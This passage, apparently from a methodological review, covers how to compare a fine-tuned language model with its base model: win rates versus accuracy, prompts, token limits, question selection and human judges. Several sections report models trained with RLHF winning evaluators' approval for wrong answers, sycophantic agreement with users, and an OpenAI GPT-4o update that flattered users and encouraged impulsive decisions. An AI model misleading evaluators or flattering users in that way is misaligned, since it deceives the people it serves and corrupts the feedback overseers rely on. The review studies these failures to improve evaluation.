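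Chandna and colleagues' critique is also incomplete. They retrained only one of the three settings, reading with the Chatbot Arena reward, and ran no human study, so nobody knows how evaluators would have judged the repaired model's wrong answers. They also tried Llama 3.1 with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing story can therefore explain why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it cannot fully explain the original decline, although they claim in their summary that it does. For programming, they found that the training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, but they did not repeat the training without those limits.

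Even if the critique is right, the evaluators approved more answers after training, and most of the additional approvals went to wrong answers, even though the evaluators had the passage and were paid for accuracy. The experiment is still good evidence that approval can rise without a rise in correctness, but poor evidence of how often that happens under RLHF with adequate inputs. The 24- and 18-point rises in false approvals should not be applied to other models.

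In an appendix experiment, Wen and colleagues repeated the RLHF with a reward for true correctness, then had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, training had rewarded the right choice but not the argument for it, so evaluators found the explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure. A preference test could easily have failed to show this improvement in correctness.

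### Preference and accuracy both up

InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used family of models trained with RLHF, is the best-known case in which both preference and correctness improved. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a raw pretrained model, and trained it first on answers written by contractors, then on the contractors' rankings of model outputs. On prompts from customers who had not contributed training data, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time.

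When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the desired behaviour, the fine-tuned model's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71% (± 4%). The fine-tuned model was the same in both comparisons, so the 14-point drop came from giving GPT-3 a better prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways. The first used tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a text in the prompt. InstructGPT models added other information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures combine models of several sizes. They also come from the same contractors who gave the preference ratings, so they are not fully independent of those ratings.

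The second was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the improvement as "small but significant". Both can be true if GPT-3's rate was low. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Contractors still preferred its outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

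After RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. Mixing the original pretraining task into the RLHF phase recovered much, but not all, of the loss without lowering preference. InstructGPT's 85% win rate coincided with a real gain in truthfulness, but the gain was much smaller than the 70 additional correct answers per hundred questions that the win rate would mean if the judge were perfect.

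*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes a way to train directly for factual accuracy without human labels. The method estimates how truthful the claims in each sampled answer are, either by comparing them with reference texts or by using the model's confidence. It then trains the model to prefer the answer with the higher average estimate.

The FLAME method of Lin and colleagues adds this kind of training to the ordinary kind. The supervised model first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For those that do, the developers replace the human-written training answers with answers from the pretrained model. In the DPO stage, they add pairs made up of the most and least accurate of several answers, as judged by a fact-checking system, and discard any pair whose answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

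The full method beat the supervised starting model on every measure in the table. The win rate against the common opponent rose from 27.1% to 51.2%, and all three FActScores rose by 3 to 10 points. Adding the factuality pairs to standard DPO, without changing the supervised stage, also raised the win rate and the FActScores, although the biography score hardly moved.

FLAME's FActScores were 5.6 to 7.1 points higher than standard DPO's, and on every set of questions its answers contained more true claims and fewer false ones. But judges gave it a win rate of only 51.2% against standard DPO, which on 805 instructions is indistinguishable from a tie. The model trained on factuality pairs alone was also more accurate than standard DPO on all three sets, but it won only 40.8% of their comparisons, so a developer choosing between those two by win rate would have picked the less accurate one.

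Lin and colleagues remark that their factuality-only training resembles the 2023 method and that such training makes a model worse at following instructions. But in their results, DPO on factuality pairs alone raised the win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%, so judges liked the resulting model more than the supervised model it started from, though less than the model trained with standard DPO. A more serious reservation about all the FLAME scores is that the fact-checker that selected the training pairs works much like FActScore, splitting answers into claims and looking them up. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning what such checkers accept.

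A preferred answer can still contain false sentences, and DPO raises their probability too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by scoring each sentence, so the model learns only from the correct parts of the preferred answer and the incorrect parts of the rejected one.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, examined whether factuality training on one subject improves accuracy on others. They measured accuracy but not preference. The base models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were already instruction-trained. Yuan and colleagues used DPO and four related methods to fine-tune them on pairs of biographies in which one version had the higher FActScore.

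DPO raised the Llama 3 model's score on new biographies from 86.4 to 91.9. But its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 56.0% on questions with a false premise, such as why somebody won a prize in a year when they did not win it, and from 74.3% to 70.2% on short questions about particular people and things. The older Llama 2 model instead gained 13 points on false-premise questions, but it also lost 3 on the short ones.

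Yuan and colleagues think that training on whole biographies is too coarse, because the model cannot tell which of the many claims made one version better. They therefore break the biographies into single facts and repeatedly ask the model whether each is true. When its answers to the same question are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, they train it to prefer the right answer. With these atomic pairs added to the DPO training, the Llama 3 model scored 67.3% on false-premise questions and 77.3% on short questions. Its average over all four tests was still below the original model's, although three of the other four training methods did raise the average above the original's.

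They attribute the poor transfer to training that had barely changed the model outside biographies. They counted how often the fine-tuned model chose a different word from the one its predecessor ranked first, and this happened about a third as often on other open-ended questions as on biographies. But they did the count with Llama 2 on FAVA questions, where accuracy had risen slightly. A 27-point fall on false-premise questions looks more like the result of training that changed the model in the wrong direction.

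### Why the results differ

These studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle much. The models' starting points alone don't explain the different results. GPT-3 and LLaMA were both raw pretrained models, which have more to gain, but RLHF made GPT-3 more truthful, while training on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers left LLaMA no better on any of the three benchmarks. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the researchers changed one part of the training and kept most of the rest.

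These studies suggest, first, that gains in correctness depend on whether the training signal can detect errors. Wen and colleagues found no gain when they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, but they did find one when they rewarded programs for passing all of them. Lin and colleagues got more accurate answers from DPO when a system with access to reference texts chose some of the pairs than when the model scored its own answers. In the reading experiment, accuracy rose after Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the story, but they changed the model and its inputs at the same time, so the effect of the reward alone is unknown.

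InstructGPT's improvements fit this pattern. Its truthfulness improved most on tasks where the source text was in the prompt and a contractor could check the answer against it. The improvement was less certain on TruthfulQA, where checking requires outside knowledge. Imitation training has no signal for errors. It rewards a model for producing the words ChatGPT would have used, and most of the words in a confident, well-organized answer are the same whether or not the facts are right.

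The other difference is whether the training data covered the knowledge being tested. Training on six thousand short factual questions improved LLaMA's Natural Questions score more than training on a far larger collection of general conversations. Biography training made both of Yuan and colleagues' models better at biographies, but when it used DPO, it also made them worse at short questions about people and things.

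Training on accurate answers about a subject can make a model less accurate if it does not already know the facts. In a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues generated training biographies with a version of the model that could look things up. These biographies had a FActScore of 55.4, against 39.1 for the model's unaided ones. After supervised training on them, the model scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 after training on its unaided biographies. The gap was wider with DPO. Using the looked-up biographies as the preferred answers lowered the score to 23.5, while choosing between the model's own attempts by FActScore raised it to 41.6. Training a model to state facts it does not know probably teaches it to state things whether it knows them or not.

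This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gudibande and colleagues, in which LLaMA improved after narrow training on ChatGPT's answers. Perhaps LLaMA already knew most of those facts and needed practice in giving them briefly, which would fit their view that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. Nobody has tested that explanation by sorting the 6,000 questions into those LLaMA could and could not answer before the training.

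Neither condition does much to predict preference. Judges preferred the standard DPO model, which was trained by a model without reference texts, and they also preferred InstructGPT, whose contractors could often check the answers. Rewarding true correctness raised approval least among all these experiments, although it was perhaps the change that should have raised approval most.

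## Choosing the base model's prompt and the test questions

Adding a few examples to GPT-3's prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate over it from 85% to 71%. Before any judge sees an answer, an evaluator chooses the opponent, its prompt, the settings to run, whether to compare the two models directly, and the test questions. Some of these choices can shift a result as much as the fine-tuning did.

### Three possible opponents

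A raw pretrained model often handles a question badly even when it knows the answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual failures: the model repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background, or answers in a way people find incoherent or unhelpful. It may also never stop, following a correct first sentence with paragraphs of unrelated text.

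One remedy is to show the base model worked examples without changing its weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues propose a method called URIAL, which puts about 1,000 tokens of fixed text before every question. The text describes a helpful, honest assistant, then gives three questions with polished answers. These answers typically open by engaging with the question, work through numbered points and end with a short summary. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 800 ordinary requests on scales from 1 to 5.

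| Llama-2 7B | Helpfulness | Factuality | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model, bare question-and-answer template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 162 |
| Raw model, examples with plain answers | 3.32 | 3.56 | 87 |
| Raw model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (Meta's fine-tune) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 247 |

URIAL raised the factuality rating by a full point, nearly to the level of Meta's fine-tune. Its examples are about other subjects, so the model can't have got the answers from them. Either the raw model can answer more accurately than it did with the bare template, or GPT-4 gave higher factuality ratings to answers that were only better presented. We can't tell which from the ratings, and a win over the raw model with the bare template is ambiguous in the same way.

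Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later got less favorable results for URIAL in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The official fine-tune had the higher average in all nine pairs of models, though URIAL was ahead on the first turn in two of them. URIAL did much worse on the second turn. With it, the base GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. So when a prompted base model does badly on follow-up questions, the cause may just be the examples in its prompt.

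The evaluator should tune the prompt on a separate set of questions, not choose its examples by their effect on the test itself. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept one that did well on MT-Bench. This raised the first-turn score of Mistral 7B v0.2 from 7.00 to 7.52, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 8.2% to 7.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, both went up. The evaluator should also take roughly as much care over the base model's prompt as over the fine-tuned model's.

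If the developer started from an instruction-trained model, the relevant comparison is with that model. On MT-Bench's first turn, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 without examples and 6.95 with URIAL, and Meta's instruction-trained version scored 8.27. If a developer fine-tuned Meta's version further and the result scored 7.8, it would be worse than the model the developer started from. It would still beat the raw model under either prompt, so the developer could announce an improvement.

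| Opponent | What a win for the fine-tune supports | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model, plain prompt | Training made the model answer requests without help | Repeated questions, invented dialogue, answers that never end |
| Raw model with worked examples | Training added something judges like that the examples did not bring out | Failure on follow-up questions, answers that copy the examples' topics |
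| Instruction-trained starting model | The latest round of training added something judges like | A prompt format the starting model was not trained on |

The second comparison removes much of the fine-tuned model's advantage from knowing the format. An evaluator can reduce that advantage further by asking the base model to write in the fine-tuned model's style.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained partly on other language models' output. Such a model has probably seen many assistant-style answers. A small win over it could mean that the fine-tuning taught little or that the base model already answered well, and only the comparison that gives the base model better prompts helps to show which.

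### Running both models under fair conditions

Using the same prompt format for both models can make the comparison unfair. Instruction-trained models are usually trained with a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that their performance drops significantly when the prompt departs from this template. A base model has usually not learned these markers. It makes more sense to give each model the format that suits its training and keep the content of the request the same.

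Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, raises a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues varied it for Mistral 7B v0.2 and found that it strongly affected the raw model's scores but barely changed the fine-tuned version's. With temperature 0 and a penalty on repeated words, the raw model scored 6.61 with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Much of the apparent benefit of URIAL's examples came from these settings. An evaluator who runs both models at temperature 1 because a chat product does so gives the fine-tuned model an advantage unrelated to knowledge. The comparison is fairer when the raw model uses its best settings, again chosen on separate questions.

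System prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, should have the same content for both models. A single line can matter, as Dubois and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4 for more or less detail. Even a shared instruction can affect the two models differently. In a small pilot in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the instruction-trained OLMo-3-7B refused requests 18.6 percentage points more often than its raw base model when the prompt described real deployment, and 33.6 points more often when it described an internal safety evaluation. Answer lengths also differed under the same prompts and sampling settings, averaging 433 tokens for the raw model and 31 for the instruction-trained one.

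Both models should also have the same tools and run on the same software. If only the fine-tune can search the web, its win shows the value of search. The program that runs the model can also change the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the weights and prompts unchanged.

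### How a token limit can decide the result

Every evaluation sets a maximum number of tokens for an answer, and a model that reaches it stops mid-sentence. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, changing only this limit between runs.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
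| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A mathematics test could plausibly inherit a default limit of 256 tokens from an older test with short answers. The risk of cutting off the answer is greater with some models because they write long reasoning first, which usually counts towards the limit even if the judge never sees it. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same Qwen model used all 256 on reasoning, wrote no final answers and scored 8.4%.

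A tight limit does the most damage to a comparison when one model writes at greater length than the other. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.4% on a group of benchmarks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Two fine-tunes, trained to reason more briefly, scored 61.0% and 62.3% while using about 2,000 tokens on average. Under a limit of 2,048 tokens, 93.3% of the base model's answers hit the limit and its score fell to 31.9%. An evaluator who had tested all three models at that limit would probably have credited the fine-tunes with a large gain in accuracy, when all they had gained was brevity. (Brevity is worth having if users will face the same limit, but it is a different claim.)

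Smaller differences also matter. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares two training methods under a 2,048-token limit. On one task, the limit cut short 25.7% of one model's reasoning and 12.5% of the other's. The paper treats that comparison as descriptive because it mixes answer quality with truncation rate. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time when they finish, and every cut-off answer counts as wrong. At those truncation rates, they would score 59% and 70%.

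Evaluators can easily detect truncation if they look for it. Verma recommends raising the length limit on a separate set of questions until almost no answers reach it and the score levels off. The evaluator should then publish the limit, the spread of answer lengths, the share of answers that hit the limit and the stopping rules, Verma advises. A comparison should report the share of answers that hit the limit separately for each model.

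Counting the responses that hit the limit misses those that stop too early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes models that, after fine-tuning, end their output before closing the reasoning block, so they never give a separate answer. In one case, 78.9% of responses to GSM8K problems were incomplete in this way, although none had reached the limit. A higher limit would not have helped. Because the fine-tuning caused the fault, these responses should count against the fine-tuned model.

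Rerunning the test with twice the token limit helps show whether truncated answers are due to the evaluator setting the limit too low or to a fault in the model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) raised the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and found that the share of truncated answers hardly changed. Most answers that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second, so it is reasonable to treat them as failures. If the share had dropped and the score had risen, the first limit would have been too low.

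### Comparing the models directly or through a third

Some developers compare the fine-tune and the base model separately with a third model, as AlpacaEval does, rather than with each other. They then subtract one win rate from the other. This is convenient because the base model's score may already be on a public leaderboard, but the difference is hard to interpret.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse contests, gives each competitor a single strength and sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two strengths. Under this model, a 10-point difference in win rate against a shared opponent can correspond to quite different gaps in strength, depending on the two win rates.

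| Base model against the third model | Fine-tune against the third model | Implied win rate of the fine-tune over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 63% |
| 2% | 12% | 87% |

Subtraction can also miss a difference entirely. Suppose the third model beats both models on 90 questions out of 100 and loses to both on the other 10. Both score 10%, so the difference is zero, yet a judge who compared the two directly might prefer the fine-tune on all 100 questions. A similar problem appears in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), which used each of 22 models in turn as the shared opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of them, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, and those comparisons are almost useless for ranking the others.

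The other difficulty is that judges can be intransitive, which means they can prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C. Even a sensible judge can do this. Suppose answer A is short and has no errors, B is longer and has one error, and C is longer still and has two. The judge notices a difference of two errors but not of one, and chooses the longer answer when it sees no difference in accuracy. B then beats A and C beats B, but A beats C. If A and C are each compared only with B, C looks better than A, although the judge prefers A when it compares the two directly.

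Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval's questions. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8.5% of questions, most often when all three models were similar in quality. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was intransitive on 21% to 23% in every group. Position bias explained some of this, but GPT-4 Turbo still produced cycles on questions where swapping the order of the answers never changed its preference. Comparing two models through a third is least reliable when they are close in quality, as a fine-tune and its base model often are.

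Averaging over many questions removes most of the cycles. With order swaps, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models, but the sizes of the differences were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. An error of 4 points won't reverse a large effect, but it can easily account for a small one. Rankings were less stable, and on average only 61% of the models kept their place when the shared opponent changed.

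Dubois and colleagues' regression for AlpacaEval can predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard from their results against one opponent. It avoids the arithmetic error of subtracting win rates. But after removing the effect of length, it gives each model a single strength on each question, which rules out cycles. Its predictions therefore assume that the problem Xu and colleagues measured doesn't occur. An evaluator who has direct votes for all three pairs of models can check for it. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the preference probability for each pair and testing whether these probabilities are consistent.

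There is seldom a good reason to compare a fine-tune with its base model through a third model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise direct comparison whenever a natural opponent exists, and the base model is about as natural an opponent as a fine-tune can have. Direct comparison also needs one judgment per question instead of two. A third model is useful for ranking the fine-tune among many competitors, and it should then be of middling strength.

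Accuracy scores don't have this weakness. Each answer is scored against a key, independently of other answers, so subtracting the base model's accuracy from the fine-tuned model's gives the exact gain in accuracy, as long as both models answered the same questions.

### Choosing the questions

The test questions must differ from the fine-tuning data in more than wording. Suppose a developer has a large model write 10,000 questions and answers from a list of templates, trains on 9,000 and tests on the rest. No test question appears in the training data, but the fine-tune has been trained on the same templates, topics and writing style, so its win rate will show how well it learned them. Holding out whole topics or source documents is safer, as is taking questions from people who had no part in making the training data. Public test questions may also have been in the base model's pretraining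 data, but this tends to help both models because the fine-tune inherits what the base model learned. A leak in the fine-tuning data helps only the fine-tune, so if its advantage shrinks on freshly written questions, a leak is a likely cause.

The questions should also resemble the ones that users will ask. A random sample of real requests is the best source, where privacy allows. General benchmarks may have a very different mix. Two-thirds of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 prompts are hard problems, many of them in software and mathematics, and the rest are creative writing, so the set would suit a medical assistant poorly. The FLAME experiments used only 241 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions as questions that call for facts. A win rate over all 805 mostly reflects requests for which factual accuracy is a minor concern.

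A representative sample may still contain few questions that help show which model is more accurate. If 5% of 1,000 questions produce discordant pairs, where exactly one model is right, only those 50 questions help. If the fine-tune alone is right on 30 of them and the base model alone on 20, the fine-tune's accuracy is 1 percentage point higher, but 50 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

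The win rate on such a test depends almost entirely on things other than correctness. Even if the fine-tune were right on all 50 discordant pairs, a perfect judge would report a win rate of only 52.5%. A judge who slightly prefers the fine-tune's style, choosing it on 53% of the concordant pairs, adds 2.85 points, which is more than the 2.5 points that correctness could add at most.

Questions of medium difficulty produce more discordant pairs, in which exactly one model is right. If each model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, and the two succeed or fail independently, exactly one will be right 9.5% of the time. The figure is the same if each has a 5% chance, but it rises to 50% if each has a 50% chance. To find such questions, an evaluator can run the base model several times on a large pool of checkable questions and keep those it answers correctly only some of the time.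 Selecting questions on which the two models disagreed in a single run is less reliable, because some of those disagreements are due to chance and will disappear in the next run.

Such a selection no longer represents what users ask, so the evaluator should report its results separately or weight them by how often such questions occur in ordinary requests. The judges should vote on these questions too. Otherwise, as in several earlier studies, nobody can tell whether the judges preferred wrong answers or never saw the facts in dispute.

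Some test questions should have no straightforward answer. "Why did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature?" has a false premise, and a correct response says that she didn't win it. If asked what Shakespeare weighed, a model should say that nobody knows. A judge who doesn't check the premise may well prefer a fluent explanation to either reply. Fine-tuning can make responses to these questions worse without any sign of harm on other questions. A test of only biographies would have missed the drop in accuracy on false-premise questions that Yuan and colleagues found in their Llama 3 model.

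These questions need to be paired with answerable ones, such as "Why did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" Otherwise a model that declines every question would get full marks. With 100 questions of each kind, that model scores 100 on the first set and 0 on the second, while a model that always gives an explanation scores 0 on the first and at most 100 on the second. A fine-tuned model has improved only if it gains more on one set than it loses on the other.

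## Using people as judges

A judge will vote against a model because of a factual error only if they notice the error and mind it more than any flaw in the other answer. Researchers have tested people on both steps, mostly in 2023 and with crowd workers. The judges have probably not changed much since then, but newer models' errors are likely harder to spot.

### How much errors lower a rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied noticing errors separately from minding them, using different people for each. One group of crowd workers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including refusal of a reasonable request, repetition, factual error, and inconsistency (misstating something in the request). The 900 answers were news summaries,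 product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models.

A regression then predicted the first group's ratings from the second group's marks. Refusals lowered ratings most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, probably because each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers.

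The low weight on factual errors may mean that raters didn't mind them or didn't notice them. The weight may also be low partly because the errors were marked unreliably, which makes any effect look smaller in a regression. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% with the cautious instruction.

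| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if all their marks were right, the crowd workers caught only about a fifth of the faulty answers when the models had no special instruction. They caught over half when the tone was cautious and less than a tenth when it was authoritative. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or so answers and could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between their marks and the crowd's is too large for these problems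 to explain.

The error markers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to check both answers for at least seven kinds of error, so few of them can have looked up many facts.

Raters also preferred assertive answers. A third group scored assertiveness, and its scores correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell which causes which, because assertive answers may really be better, or people may perceive good answers as assertive. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that tone affects ratings, since answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings and the authoritative instruction raised ratings slightly. But instructions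 about tone also change content, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the errors directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the number of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length (about 100 or 50 words). They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included recommending ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress.

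The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts", GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Each cell gives the rating of the long version, then the short one.

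| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
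| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

The crowd workers' ratings imply that a long correct answer would beat a long answer with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts' ratings. Unlike the experts, crowd workers also rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. But the experts rated short correct answers about the same as long answers with several minor errors, so length made up for minor errors with them too. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so differences of a few dozen points in their ratings may be noise.

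The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. GPT-4 and Claude-1 favoured the first answer, while the experts favoured the second and called more ties. Wu and Aji contradict themselves about the crowd workers. In the introduction they describe the workers as almost unbiased, but in the analysis they say the workers clearly preferred the first answer.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment with subtler material. The researchers generated pairs of long factual answers with GPT-4o mini and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Non-expert annotators called a tie 18% of the time and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of their other verdicts, or about 63% of all verdicts. They clearly detected some of the errors. But the same model had written both answers, so differences in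 style competed less with the errors than they usually would between a fine-tune and its base model.

### Agreement with the user

If a user states an opinion, a model can please by agreeing with it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference data for 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more assertive than the other. They then used these labels to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature, including agreement with the user, changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

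Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between an answer that corrected a misconception, with an explanation, and one that convincingly endorsed it. The test covered 266 misconceptions, and five people judged each pair without being allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. It was easier in another respect, since the judges were not the users who held the mistaken belief, and someone who holds it may find the endorsement more appealing.

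*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates agreement with users who are wrong from agreement with users who are right, which is not a fault. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How strongly people reward unwarranted agreement therefore seems to depend on who the judges are and what the evaluator asks them, although the datasets also contain different conversations.

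These people were all judging text for a website or a researcher. In a live study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants instead talked with a model themselves. Those who got sycophantic replies rated them as higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right.

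OpenAI ran into the same problem with a product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. Before the release, OpenAI compared the update with the existing version in a small A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others the old. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response.

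By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

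OpenAI published neither a win rate nor any measurement of accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether the updated model made more factual errors. The A/B test probably measured users' preferences accurately enough, but OpenAI was wrong to treat those preferences as sufficient evidence that the new model was better. It has since said that it will block a release over hallucination, deception or personality problems even when A/B results look good.

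### Citations

People comparing two answers may just count the sources instead of using them to tell which answer is right. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that can search the web. Users saw two anonymous answers in random positions. Answers with more citations won more often, and so did longer ones.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their statistical model of votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27. With either coefficient, an answer one unit ahead on the normalized scale, but otherwise evenly matched, would win about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers stress that these results are correlational. Answers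 with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons, and the labels depend on the language model having read the pages correctly.

The same researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on the ordinary Chatbot Arena, with citations hidden. For factual lookups, users still preferred the version with search, although the two did about equally well over all 544 comparisons. People could apparently tell which answer was better informed without seeing any links, but they may instead have liked the exact dates and figures, which a model can also invent.

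If the fine-tuned model cites sources and the base model doesn't, the evaluator should have someone open the links. Hiding the citations keeps them from influencing the vote, but it also removes the judge's quickest way to check the answer.

### Choosing and preparing the judges

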